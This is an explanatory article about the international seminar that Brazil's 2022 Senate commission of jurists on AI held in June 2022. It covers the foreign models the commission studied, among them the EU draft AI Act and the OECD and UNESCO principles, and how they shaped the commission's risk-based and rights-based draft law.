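# The June 2022 international seminar of Brazil's Senate commission of jurists on AI, and the foreign models it studied

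## What was Brazil's commission of jurists on AI, and why did it look abroad?

The commission of jurists (CJSUBIA, after its Portuguese name) was a temporary body of 18 legal experts that drafted an artificial intelligence law for Brazil's Senate in 2022. Its job was to write a text that senators could adopt in place of three AI bills already before them. It held public hearings in Brazil, invited written comments, studied foreign laws and, on 9 and 10 June 2022, ran an international seminar with academics, officials and advocates from abroad. It delivered its draft on 6 December 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced a bill based on it, PL 2338/2023, the following year.

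### Three bills and a replacement

Two of the three bills began in the Senate. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* attributes PL 5.051/2019 to Senator Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 to Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. The third, PL 21/2020, came from the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, and pushed the Senate to act. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed it and Deputy Luísa Canziani rewrote it. The Chamber passed her version on 29 September 2021 by 413 votes to 15, according to a client note from the law firm TozziniFreire, *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021).

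The Chamber had voted under an urgency procedure. IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a blog post from a Brazilian internet research institute, criticized the "exaggerated haste" and called the bill a defective clone of other proposals. The Senate slowed the process. On 17 February 2022 Pacheco created the commission by a formal act, and Senado Federal (2022) logs its progress meeting by meeting. Whatever the Senate approved would still have to go back to the Chamber, which could choose between its own text and the Senate's.

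Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was its rapporteur, the member who combines the contributions and presents the text. Several other members had direct experience of technology regulation. Danilo Doneda had worked on the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, and Miriam Wimmer was serving at the authority that enforces it.

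All 18 members were lawyers, because the Senate's internal rules allow only people with legal training on such a body. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, welcomed the wider debate but objected that the commission had no Black or Indigenous members and drew too many of its members from a few regions. According to IRIS, the commission held the public hearings in response to that complaint.

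### What the Chamber had passed

Two approaches to regulating AI recur throughout what followed. Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. A company whose software screens job applicants might have to test it for bias and keep records, while the maker of a spam filter would have few or no obligations. Rights-based regulation gives enforceable rights to the people an AI system affects. Someone denied a loan by a bank's software could demand an explanation and contest the decision, whatever the software's risk class. The commission's draft eventually combined both approaches.

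PL 21/2020 did rather little of either. The full text (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023) has ten articles, made up largely of lists. Article 5 sets out eight principles, some of them weak even for principles. The neutrality principle is expressly a recommendation that developers and operators look for unlawful bias and try to reduce it. The transparency principle has more substance. It gives people a right to know when they are dealing with a chatbot and who operates the system. Where fundamental rights face a relevant risk, they may also learn the general criteria by which the system works, except for trade secrets. But the bill has no penalties and no dedicated regulator. It leaves enforcement to whichever agency already oversees a sector and encourages companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, which could then count as a sign of compliance.

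Article 6 requires public authorities to keep any intervention proportionate to the concrete dangers of each system. They must weigh those dangers against the system's likely benefits and the risks of comparable systems that do not use AI. When an authority finds high risk in a particular case, it may request information about safety measures, but the finding has no other direct consequence. The bill does not list high-risk uses or set out a test for identifying them.

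Bismarck told the commission's first meeting, on 30 March 2022, that he and his colleagues had deliberately avoided trying to foresee everything that AI involves, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). They wanted a law of principles that left room for Brazilian patents, university research and new wealth. This is a respectable position when a technology is changing fast, but it meant that nobody reading the bill could tell what a given company had to do.

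### The chair's criticism

Cueva raised that problem first when he opened the seminar on 9 June. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of the day, records him reporting other people's criticisms of the bill and largely agreeing with them. Critics had said, "not without reason" in his words, that its norms were vague and ambiguous and that it gave no criteria for applying them to concrete cases. He added that, unlike the European proposal, the bill contained no absolute prohibitions and did not define high-risk AI in advance. He said the drafters had chosen this approach because they thought later laws, regulators or industry bodies could better follow the technology as it matured in each sector.

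Cueva criticized PL 21/2020 most strongly on liability, the question of who pays when a system causes harm. The bill made fault the default, so a victim would normally have to show that somebody had acted carelessly or with intent. The alternative, strict liability, requires payment for harm without proof of fault. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, a fault rule requires the pedestrian to show what the maker or operator did wrong, which may involve software that no outsider has seen. Under strict liability, the pedestrian only has to show that the robot caused the injury. Cueva said that choosing fault as the primary model ran against the worldwide trend and lacked the caution that Europe had shown. He also relayed critics' suggestion of compulsory insurance, as for inherently dangerous activities, with a fund for harm that no policy covered.

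Cueva was wrong to say that the bill's liability rule ignored consumer protection law. Article 6 makes a business liable regardless of fault when its AI harms a consumer, up to its actual share in causing the damage, and refers expressly to Brazil's Consumer Defence Code. A further paragraph makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for harm that their agents cause. The general fault rule is only a guideline for future norms, and it does not apply where another statute provides otherwise. It would still have mattered for people outside those relationships, such as a rejected job applicant, but the gap was narrower than Cueva told the seminar. The criticism that the bill was vague is much stronger.

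### Foreign models were already in the room

Cueva also told the seminar that he thought the bill was inspired by the draft EU AI Act, then before the European Parliament, and by work at the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation. He said the Chamber had taken from them a detailed and restrictive definition of an AI system and the idea of fitting rules to risk and context. He said it had also borrowed the United States' decentralised approach, in which many agencies each intervene only where needed in their own field and no single body supervises all AI.

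The text fits this account reasonably well. Article 6 calls for action sector by sector, with specific rules only when "absolutely necessary", though the United States is not the only country to favor sectoral regulators. Congresso em Foco reports that Canziani told the Chamber the drafters had taken the best of the world's experience in regulating AI. If Cueva's account of the text's origins is right, they took the language of risk from Europe but left out the bans and the high-risk list that give it legal force.

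The commission was also familiar with European ideas from the start. At the March meeting, Cueva described the EU's risk-based proposal, giving examples such as subliminal techniques that bypass a person's awareness and some uses of biometric identification. He named five principles, from inclusive growth to accountability, on which he saw relative consensus, and referred to studies by the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Members approved a work plan that morning, annexed to Senado Federal's *Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas*, that listed the grading of risks and "unacceptable" risks among the topics for debate. The seminar therefore cannot have introduced the commission to risk-based regulation, and could at most have changed how members used the idea.

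### Why ask foreigners at all?

The seminar's official purpose, according to the work plan, was to establish the state of the art in proposals for regulating AI. There was very little finished law to study. At the commission's first meeting, Estela Aranha, a member, observed that no existing statute regulated AI so broadly, and her colleague Victor Marcel Pinheiro that no settled international standard existed. Doneda contrasted AI with the LGPD and Brazil's internet law of 2014, whose underlying concepts had been debated for years by the time Congress passed them. Because the leading regulatory models were still drafts, it made sense to question the people who were writing and criticising them.

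A more practical reason to look abroad was compatibility with other countries' rules, which Mendes listed among her premises for any regulation. Mariana Valente, another member, gave an example of what happens without it. Several countries, mostly rich ones, let researchers and developers mine copyrighted databases to build AI, but Brazil did not. Foreigners could therefore mine data about Brazilians where their own law permitted it, while Brazilian developers lacked the same freedom at home.

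Bruno Bioni wanted the seminar to draw on the global south as well as the north, so that any model would suit Brazil's social and economic conditions. Mendes similarly said in her opening remarks on 9 June that the subject was universal, but that the commission also had to consider Brazil's particular circumstances. Witnesses at the public hearings had shown that the country's inequality, discrimination and structural racism can make AI's risks worse.

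In March, she had warned of hiring systems that learn from biased historical data, and of people who lose their liberty because police software matches the wrong face. Past hiring and policing in Brazil have disproportionately harmed Black people, and such errors are likely to do the same. A risk category copied from the European Union could miss or understate that harm.

### The seminar and the timetable

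Under its rules, the commission had 120 days from 30 March, with a break for the parliamentary recess in late July, and was due to finish on 12 August. The plan had three stages: public participation, then working meetings and the study of foreign experience, then drafting. Hearings took place on 28 and 29 April and on 12 and 13 May. On the morning the seminar opened, Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was handling the three bills in the Senate, announced that the commission would get another 120 days, and a formal act of 14 July confirmed the extension. He also said that the seminar closed the information-gathering stage, and that members would spend the coming months studying what they had collected and producing the final document.

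According to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission set up five working groups on 18 May and then began drafting, three weeks before any foreign expert spoke. One group dealt with rights and governance rules. Another, under Bioni, dealt with risk categories and algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented studies of how a system may affect people's rights and how to reduce the harm. The jurists had therefore already divided up their work along those lines when the seminar began, though they still had six months to change their minds.

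The meeting was a hybrid. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 7ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022) records that the first day took place in a Senate committee room, with 90 minutes for each panel. The foreign speakers whose talks open the two days' transcripts joined by video and spoke through simultaneous interpreters. The first of them, the German jurist Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, had trouble immediately because he could not switch off the interpretation in his ear. Speakers on the second morning had up to 20 minutes each, and Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 10 June records Wimmer asking them to talk slowly for the interpreters.

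| Day | Panel | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 1 | Democracy and fundamental rights as foundations of AI regulation |
| 9 June | 2 | Challenges of regulation: experience in different countries |
| 9 June | 3 | Transparency, bias and due process in automated decisions |
| 10 June | 4 | Data protection and AI regulation |
| 10 June | 5 | Regulatory techniques and the risk-based approach |
| 10 June | 6 | Markets and expertise: views from different sectors |
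| 10 June | 7 | Systems of liability |

The programme matched the gaps in PL 21/2020 fairly closely, with separate panels on risk, liability and the rights of people subject to automated decisions. The guest list leaned towards the global North. The commission's final report lists 20 speakers for the first five panels, including two European Commission officials, a lawyer from the US Federal Trade Commission and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Only two of the 20, Maria Paz Canales of Derechos Digitales and Teki Akuetteh Falconer of the Africa Digital Rights Hub, represented organisations rooted in Latin America or Africa. Counting by employer leaves out where speakers come from and what they work on, but the list still fell some way short of the balance Bioni had hoped for.

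The commission did most of its remaining work in private meetings through the second half of the year and approved its report unanimously on 1 December. Doneda was too ill to attend that session, and he died before the commission met again five days later to hand over the text. At that last meeting, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 6 December, Cueva described a draft of just over 40 articles. The accompanying report ran to over 900 pages, much of it a record of what Brazilian and foreign witnesses had told the commission.

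## Which foreign laws and international principles did the commission study?

The commission's final report contains one systematic comparison of foreign approaches, a study of AI regulators in 31 of the 38 countries that belonged to the OECD in 2022. The report has no separate chapter on the EU draft AI Act or on the AI principles of the OECD and UNESCO. Members did know the European proposal. Cueva had summarised it at their first meeting, and the statement of reasons in Senado Federal refers to European and American plans for impact assessments. But readers have to piece together the commission's view of the proposal from its meetings, the seminar and the commission's own draft.

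### The study of 31 countries

The Senate's in-house research service, the Legislative Consultancy, prepared the comparison. Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records that Mendes thanked Frederico D'Almeida, a Senate consultant who also sat on the commission, for numerous technical notes. The report credits the comparison only to the consultancy, without naming individuals.

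The assignment covered only the powers, composition and workings of the authorities that would regulate AI, not foreign AI law in general. The consultants read national AI strategies, rules for particular sectors and guidelines, many of which they found through the OECD's online policy observatory. They translated foreign-language documents with Google Translate and corrected the results where they thought necessary. Their footnotes record website visits from 6 June to at least 21 June 2022, so members cannot have had the finished study when the foreign experts spoke on 9 and 10 June.

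The comparative study omits seven OECD countries, including Portugal and Spain, because the consultants found nothing relevant to report. Because it was limited to the OECD, it also left out China, India and all of Africa. Latin America is represented by Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Bioni used the handover of the report to praise a library of material that put the global north and south on an equal footing, but the comparative study does not do this.

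Its main finding was that governments' approaches varied. Some relied on ethical guidance and others on the regulators of each sector. Some had working institutions, while others had not made a concrete proposal. The consultants thought that Japan and the United Kingdom had examined the alternatives most deeply, that South Korea had done most to remove legal barriers, and that Germany stood out for its number of initiatives. Many countries, especially in the EU, seemed unwilling to write national rules and preferred to follow supranational bodies. The consultants did not rank the models or recommend one to Brazil.

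That reluctance within the EU makes the missing chapter a bigger problem. Ireland's entry mentions the planned European AI Board and Austria's notes support for common European rules, but both give little detail about what those rules would require.

### The EU draft AI Act

The European Commission published its proposed regulation on 21 April 2021. A regulation is a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and national governments were still amending the proposal when the seminar met.

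It is usually described as a pyramid with four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the use is banned, with some exceptions for police.
- **High risk:** the system may go on sale only if it meets a long list of legal requirements.
- **Limited risk:** people must know what they are dealing with, for example a chatbot or a faked video.
- **Minimal risk:** the proposal adds no compulsory duties, though companies may adopt voluntary codes.

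The pyramid's levels can overlap in the articles. For instance, the duty to disclose a chatbot could also apply to a high-risk system.

Article 5 banned four practices. The first was using subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The second was using systems that cause such harm by exploiting the weaknesses of a group due to age or disability. Public authorities could not use social scoring, or rating people's trustworthiness from their conduct or personal characteristics, if the score led to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated part of life. Police could not use real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces.

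The police ban had large exceptions. Officers could still use live facial recognition to search for particular crime victims or missing children, respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in listed serious crimes. They generally needed prior approval from a court or an independent authority, and a national law permitting the practice. The ban also did not cover facial recognition on recorded footage, which the proposal classified as high-risk.

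A system could enter the high-risk category through the product it belonged to or through the use made of it. Under the product rule, AI was high-risk if it was a safety component of something like a machine or medical device, or was itself such a product, and existing EU law already required an outside body to assess that product. Under the use rule, it was high-risk if its purpose appeared in an annex. The annex covered eight areas:

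- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The European Commission could later add uses within those eight areas if they posed a comparable risk. Adding a ninth area would have required new legislation. The list gave companies far more certainty than PL 21/2020, but it missed harmful uses that nobody had added to it.

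Most duties fell on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have had to manage risks throughout the system's life, check its training data for possible bias, and keep technical documentation. The software would have had to log its operation automatically, allow effective human oversight, and be suitably accurate and secure. After the sale, the company would have had to monitor the software's performance and report serious incidents.

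In the proposal, "user" meant the employer that bought the software, not the rejected applicant. Users had lighter duties, which were to follow the provider's instructions, keep logs under their control, watch for problems and make sure that any data they supplied suited the system's purpose. Mendes later told the commission that the draft said "operator" instead because Brazilians would take "user" to mean a consumer.

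Before sale, the provider had to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the legal requirements. For most uses listed in the annex, the provider did this itself. Remote biometric identification could require assessment by an independent body, depending on whether the provider had followed recognised technical standards. AI inside regulated products went through the product's existing procedure. The provider then signed a declaration, applied the CE mark used on toys and appliances, and, for most of the listed uses, entered the system in a public EU database.

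National authorities would supervise the market and could demand documents and order a dangerous system off the market. A European board would help them coordinate. Fines for banned practices or for breaking the rules on training data could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

The proposal gave affected people, such as a rejected applicant, no right to complain to a supervisory authority, no general right to an explanation and no claim to compensation. They could use data protection and anti-discrimination law, but the draft was designed to protect them through duties on providers, enforced by public authorities. It also did not require users of AI systems to assess how their particular deployment might affect fundamental rights.

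The EU adopted a revised AI Act in 2024, adding a right to complain, a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, and rules for general-purpose AI models. The main duties for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and member states negotiated over the change in 2026.

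### The OECD and UNESCO texts

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019. The Recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives set by humans and with varying degrees of autonomy. This definition covers both credit-scoring models and robots. It does not depend on any one programming technique, which helps it remain applicable as technology changes but also makes it very broad.

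The recommendation follows a system through its life cycle: design, data collection and model building, then testing, deployment, and operation with continued monitoring. These phases often repeat. If a hospital retrains a diagnostic tool on new patients, for example, it has to test the tool again. The OECD attached five value-based principles to this cycle:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
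2. Human-centred values and fairness.
3. Transparency and explainability.
4. Robustness, security and safety.
5. Accountability.

The OECD's transparency principle includes giving people harmed by a system's output plain information about the factors and logic behind it, so they can challenge it. The safety principle calls for continuous risk management in every phase of the system's life cycle. But the OECD did not list high-risk uses or say which risks were unacceptable.

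There is decent evidence that the commission used this text. In March 2022, Cueva saw relative consensus on five principles, which ran from inclusive growth to accountability, as the OECD's do. Palhares and Villela (2023) wrote in a law-firm note, *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*, that the final report drew on the OECD's recommendations, as PL 21/2020 had. Mendes said more generally that many international documents inspired the draft's definition of AI.

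Brazil adhered to the recommendation in 2019, though it is not an OECD member. It also wanted to join the organisation, which adopted a roadmap for Brazil's accession on 10 June 2022, the second day of the seminar. The consultants do not give Brazil's bid to join as a reason for studying OECD countries. Adherence is a political commitment, so a person denied a loan cannot sue a bank for breaching the OECD principles, and the OECD cannot fine Brazil for ignoring them.

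UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is broader and in places stricter. UNESCO's 193 member states, including Brazil, adopted it in November 2021. It recommends that governments introduce ethical impact assessments to identify a system's benefits and risks and set out measures to prevent, reduce and monitor harm. The assessments should cover human rights, particularly those of marginalised people, and effects on work and the environment. Governments should set an assessment procedure, particularly for public authorities, and allow citizens to take part.

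UNESCO's recommendation also rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. This goes further than the European proposal, which banned scoring only by or for public authorities and allowed police exceptions for live biometric identification. But UNESCO chose a recommendation over a treaty, so its rejection is not legally binding. States report on their progress and decide for themselves what to put into national law. There is much less evidence that the commission studied this text closely than there is for the OECD's.

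### What individual countries were doing

The United States had no general AI statute. The consultants traced its policy from a presidential order of February 2019 to a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in November 2020. Under the memorandum, agencies could adopt narrow rules for specific, identifiable risks in the private use of AI. They were to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an impossibly high standard, and to consider not regulating unless a uniform national standard was essential. Enforcement therefore stayed with existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which used laws that mostly predated modern AI. A national committee launched in April 2022 had only an advisory role.

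The memorandum told agencies to compare the costs and benefits of AI with those of the systems it would complement or replace. Article 6 of PL 21/2020 contains a very similar test. The resemblance supports Cueva's view that the Chamber had looked to the United States, though it does not prove that the Chamber borrowed the test.

The United Kingdom also relied on sectoral regulators, but its government had begun to doubt whether that was enough. In its 2021 strategy, the government acknowledged inconsistent rules and overlapping mandates. It put forward three options: removing some existing burdens, keeping the sectoral system, or adding principles or rules that applied to AI across sectors. It had not settled on an approach that Brazil's drafters could copy.

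Japan had developed a fuller argument for voluntary rules. An expert group reporting to its economy ministry in 2021 argued that detailed legislation would be hard to keep up to date with AI and could hold back innovation. It preferred to set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. Companies that tried this found it too hard to turn principles into office procedures, so the group proposed non-binding guidelines to help them do so. It considered binding requirements for AI across all sectors unnecessary for the time being. It also identified a serious weakness in ordinary fault liability, which may leave victims without compensation if nobody can establish whose negligence caused the injury.

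Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions is binding but applies only to federal bodies. Officials complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places a system in one of four levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The report gives the directive one sentence, although it was a working example of impact assessment, a tool that would later have its own section in the commission's draft. The report's entry on Canada also omits the wider AI bill that the Canadian government introduced on 16 June 2022, while the consultants were still collecting documents.

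Mendes overstated the case on 1 December when he told colleagues that all the models and proposals then under way graded AI by risk. Besides Japan's experts, an Estonian government task force had seen no need for a separate AI act, because it regarded AI systems as tools whose actions the law could attribute to the people or bodies using them. In Germany, a government-appointed ethics commission had recommended sorting AI into risk classes in advance, but members of a parliamentary study commission disagreed about the idea. Many of these governments discussed risk, but far fewer proposed legal categories based on it.

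### How the models compare

| Model in June 2022 | Binding force | Who decides what is risky | Rights of affected people | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft AI Act | Binding once adopted | Lawmakers, through bans and lists that the European Commission could extend | Notice in some cases, but no right of complaint | National authorities, with large fines |
| OECD principles | Political commitment | Organisations developing or using AI, guided by governments | Information and a chance to challenge harmful outputs, as principles | Peer pressure and reporting |
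| UNESCO recommendation | Political commitment | States and those carrying out assessments | Broad human rights protections and remedies, as recommendations | Reporting by states |
| United States | Existing laws, plus guidance to agencies | Each agency in its own field | Whatever existing laws provide | Existing agencies and courts |
| Japan | Mostly voluntary guidance, plus sector laws | Companies, and regulators in some sectors | Whatever existing laws provide | Limited for the guidance |
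| Canada's directive | Binding on federal bodies | Officials, using a standard questionnaire | Notice, explanation and means of challenge | Oversight within government |

The European and American approaches to risk differ mainly in timing. European lawmakers proposed to classify hiring software as high-risk in advance, whichever company sold it, so that a company would know its duties before it built anything. An American agency would more often wait for evidence of a particular problem. This avoids burdening harmless systems, but people may be harmed before the agency has the evidence to act.

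The texts with the most generous language on rights had the weakest enforcement. The OECD and UNESCO both wanted people to be able to challenge harmful decisions, but neither could give them a legal claim. The EU draft provided for inspectors and heavy fines, but had no complaint procedure for the people it was meant to protect. Canada combined enforcement with a way to challenge decisions, but only for its own federal administration. For decisions by private banks or employers, Brazil's own LGPD already gave people more recourse than the EU draft, because its Article 20 lets them request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data.

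## How far did foreign models shape the commission's risk-based draft?

The commission took most of its risk categories from the EU draft AI Act, in places almost word for word. The rights, the liability rule and the fines came largely from other sources, both Brazilian and European. The June seminar probably changed the basic design little, because Brazilian witnesses had already presented much the same design to the commission that spring.

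### Why combine risk with rights?

The drafters gave their reasons in a statement at the front of the final report, published by Senado Federal. They wanted to protect the weakest party, the person whose loan or welfare benefit already depends on AI. They also wanted companies to have predictable rules, and they denied that Congress had to trade one aim against the other. Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, repeated much of this reasoning word for word when he justified his bill.

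Rights also cover cases that a list of high-risk uses misses. For example, the draft does not list tenant screening as high-risk, although a regulator might consider housing an essential service. Either way, a tenant rejected by a landlord's software could demand an explanation, and could contest the rejection because it significantly affects her interests.

### How the draft works

Under the commission's draft, a provider must make a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before the system goes on sale or into service. Mendes told the commission on 1 December 2022 that this would be simple, since the provider only has to check the system against the list, according to minutes published by Senado Federal. The provider keeps a record of the assessment even if it finds that the system is not high-risk. The EU draft did not require such a record from makers of low-risk systems. The Brazilian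 regulator can reclassify the system and punish a false or incomplete assessment.

The draft's three outright bans, which cover excessive risk, correspond to the first three in the EU draft: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. The first two are broader than the European versions. The EU draft protected groups vulnerable through age or disability, whereas the Brazilian text gives these only as examples, so poverty might count too. The Brazilian text also bans manipulation that leads people to act against the law's "foundations", which include human rights and consumer protection and are vague grounds for a prohibition.

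The Brazilian draft has a separate article on live facial recognition. Police could use the technology only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. The case would have to involve a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, a missing person or victim, or a crime in progress. The EU draft also allowed exceptions, but the one for suspects covered only listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Brazil's draft was stricter about who could authorise use, but it applied to a wider range of crimes.

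Article 17 lists 14 high-risk uses, among them hiring, credit scoring, education, criminal investigation and border control. Most have a counterpart in the EU annex, but health applications and autonomous vehicles do not, because the EU draft dealt with them mainly through existing product law. The commission did not adopt that separate treatment and put all high-risk uses on one list.

Mendes said the list was not just illustrative, so that companies would know whether it covered them. But the regulator could add to it, and to the list of bans, whenever a use met at least one of nine criteria. One criterion is that a system could negatively affect the use of a service, which is true of almost any system. The regulator would first have to consult the public and any sector regulator, and analyse the likely effects of the change. Even so, this power is much wider than the European Commission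 would have had, since the European Commission could not have added bans.

The commission's draft requires every provider and operator, whatever the risk, to take governance measures on transparency, data management and security, which departs from the EU draft. High-risk systems also need technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, human oversight and controls on bias. Public bodies must hold a consultation before they use a high-risk system, and must stop using it if they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks found. The duties for high-risk systems follow the EU draft closely, but without the conformity assessment and CE mark.

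The algorithmic impact assessment takes the place of the European conformity check. A functionally independent team prepares it, identifies the risks, works out how to reduce them and monitors the results. The team must weigh benefits as well as the probability and severity of harm, and record any remaining risk. If harm could be irreversible, it must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets.

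The draft's rules on impact assessment are in line with points that two speakers made at the June seminar. Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic of Turin had called for a human rights assessment done in advance and kept separate from the data protection assessment. Eike Gräf of the European Commission acknowledged that those who use a system are well placed to see its risks, although the EU proposal put most duties on providers. The Brazilian draft requires both providers and those who use the system to carry out the assessment.

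Under the commission's draft, everyone affected by an AI system can ask for an explanation. The company must provide it free of charge within 15 days, a deadline it can extend once. People can contest a decision that has legal or other significant effects on them and request human review. The operator can refuse only if it proves that human review is impossible, and must then offer an effective alternative. The 2021 EU draft had no equivalent chapter on rights.

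**Liability and supervision.** The draft applies strict liability to high-risk and excessive-risk systems. For other systems, it presumes fault unless the company disproves it. The government would designate a central authority to enforce the law alongside the sector regulators. Fines could reach 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per infraction. The LGPD uses the same formula, which is far below the EU draft's 6% of worldwide turnover.

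### A loan refused

A bank might score loan applicants with its own AI system. The system could mark down a woman with a good record because it has learned that people from her mostly Black neighbourhood default more often.

| Question | PL 21/2020 | EU draft AI Act | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system high-risk? | No list; an authority decides case by case | Yes, unless a small provider built it for its own use | Yes, with no exception for small providers |
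| What must the bank do first? | Nothing specific to credit scoring | Manage risks, check data, document the system and pass a conformity assessment within banking supervision | Classify the system, test it, control bias and complete an impact assessment |
| What can she demand? | The general criteria, if her fundamental rights face a relevant risk | Nothing under the draft itself | Notice, an explanation, correction of her data, and human review |
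| Who pays for unlawful harm? | The bank, regardless of fault, if she counts as a consumer | Left to other laws | The bank, regardless of fault |

Under the EU draft, the supervisor might have discovered the problem with the neighbourhood data and ordered the bank to fix it, but the woman might never have known. Under the commission's draft, the bank would have to tell her the main factors behind her score, and she could argue that her address was standing in for her race. The draft calls this indirect discrimination, which it defines as the use of an apparently neutral criterion that puts a particular group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification.

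The commission's draft adds less to existing Brazilian law than the table suggests. The LGPD already gives people a right to a review of fully automated decisions, and Brazil's 2011 credit-records law lets borrowers ask for the main criteria used to assess them. The draft also covers partly automated decisions and provides for a human reviewer, which the LGPD does not require. It changes little about compensation for a borrower, because consumer law already makes the bank strictly liable. A rejected job applicant, who is not a consumer, would gain more.

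### What the commission credited to foreign sources

The statement of reasons credits foreign models in only a few places. The drafters gave impact assessment its own section because of its prominence in existing and planned American and European regulation. They took their definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had adopted with constitutional force in 2022. These definitions are unrelated to the risk tiers.

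Commission member Juliano Maranhão acknowledged at a meeting on 1 December that international experience had guided the decision to focus on the relations between providers, operators and affected people. As a result, the draft left AI's effects on jobs and the environment largely to later policy.

The wording of the high-risk list shows that the commission drew on the EU draft, although it does not credit that draft for the list in its statement of reasons. One Brazilian entry covers police analysis of large, complex data sets, related or unrelated, from different sources or in different formats. The corresponding European entry has the same elements in the same order, and both end with the aim to "identify unknown patterns or discover hidden relationships in the data", a match too close to have arisen independently.

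In parts of the high-risk list, the commission calls a human being a *pessoa singular*, the term used in Portugal and in the Portuguese versions of EU laws. Elsewhere it uses *pessoa natural*, the normal term in Brazilian law. Somebody seems to have worked from the official Portuguese translation without adapting every phrase.

The rules on human oversight also match. Both texts require that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and both list these five abilities in the same order.

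The case for European influence on the risk categories is therefore very strong, stronger than the commission's own account of its sources suggests. But that influence may not have come through the seminar. Bioni, who led the group on risk, thanked two researchers from Data Privacy Brasil, a Brazilian research organisation, for their help. Data Privacy Brasil (2024) later compared PL 2338/2023 with foreign laws, bills and non-binding texts. People with that kind of knowledge could have found the EU annex without the seminar.

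### What Brazilians had already said

The commission had held four days of public hearings before the foreign experts spoke. The final report describes risk-based regulation as the dominant position among the speakers. Some of them were passing on European ideas. Dora Kaufman, a professor in São Paulo, recommended concentrating on high-risk applications, as the European Commission was doing. Another speaker, João Paulo Cândia Veiga, preferred to use the OECD's levels of risk as a guideline.

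Speakers at the hearings also discussed combining risk regulation with rights. Ivar Hartmann, a law professor, said Congress could do both and had to decide how much of each to include. José Renato Laranjeira of LAPIN, a Brazilian internet policy group, proposed a mixture of the two in which the law would apply to every system, with more care for those that could do more damage. His proposal is close to the design the commission adopted, and it is the best evidence against the idea that foreign speakers supplied that design.

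Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records Mendes's summary of the hearings on 18 May, including one witness's complaint that none of the three pending bills set out a procedure for assessing risk. The four-stage impact assessment addresses that complaint, though it may also draw on American and European practice.

In the same speech she mentioned Kaufman's account of a European Parliament proposal. The proposal would have imposed strict liability for high-risk AI and presumed fault for all other AI, the same rule that the commission later wrote into its draft. So the liability model was very probably European, but a Brazilian brought it to the commission, and its source was not the EU's draft AI Act. The European Commission did not adopt that scheme in its own liability proposal of September 2022.

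Members may have found liability the hardest part. Mendes said the whole text had unanimous support, but BMA, a law firm, reported that members had not all agreed on liability. Both accounts could be true if some members compromised to reach an agreed text.

Domestic law accounts for other parts of the draft. Mendes compared the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups with practices that the Consumer Defence Code already prohibits, and doubted that the ban was much of an innovation. In an analysis hosted by JFPE, the federal court in Pernambuco, Diego Machado observed that Brazilian data protection law already combines rights with a risk-based approach. But that law, the LGPD, draws a good deal on European data protection law, so the Brazilian and European influences are not entirely separate.

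The rules on live facial recognition also had strong local support. The drafters said the rules responded to dangers described in many of the contributions they received. Several Brazilian witnesses had wanted police use of facial recognition banned, and one called the technology inescapably racist. The commission set conditions on its use instead of banning it.

The seminar's panel on the risk-based approach may have helped members settle details, but the commission was already working on risk by then. It also did not take all the advice it heard. Stuart Russell wanted regulators to treat social media and games that can manipulate behaviour as high-risk, but the draft's high-risk list includes neither. Without the seminar, the draft would probably still have had bans, a high-risk list and impact assessments.

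### Did Brazil copy an unfinished law?

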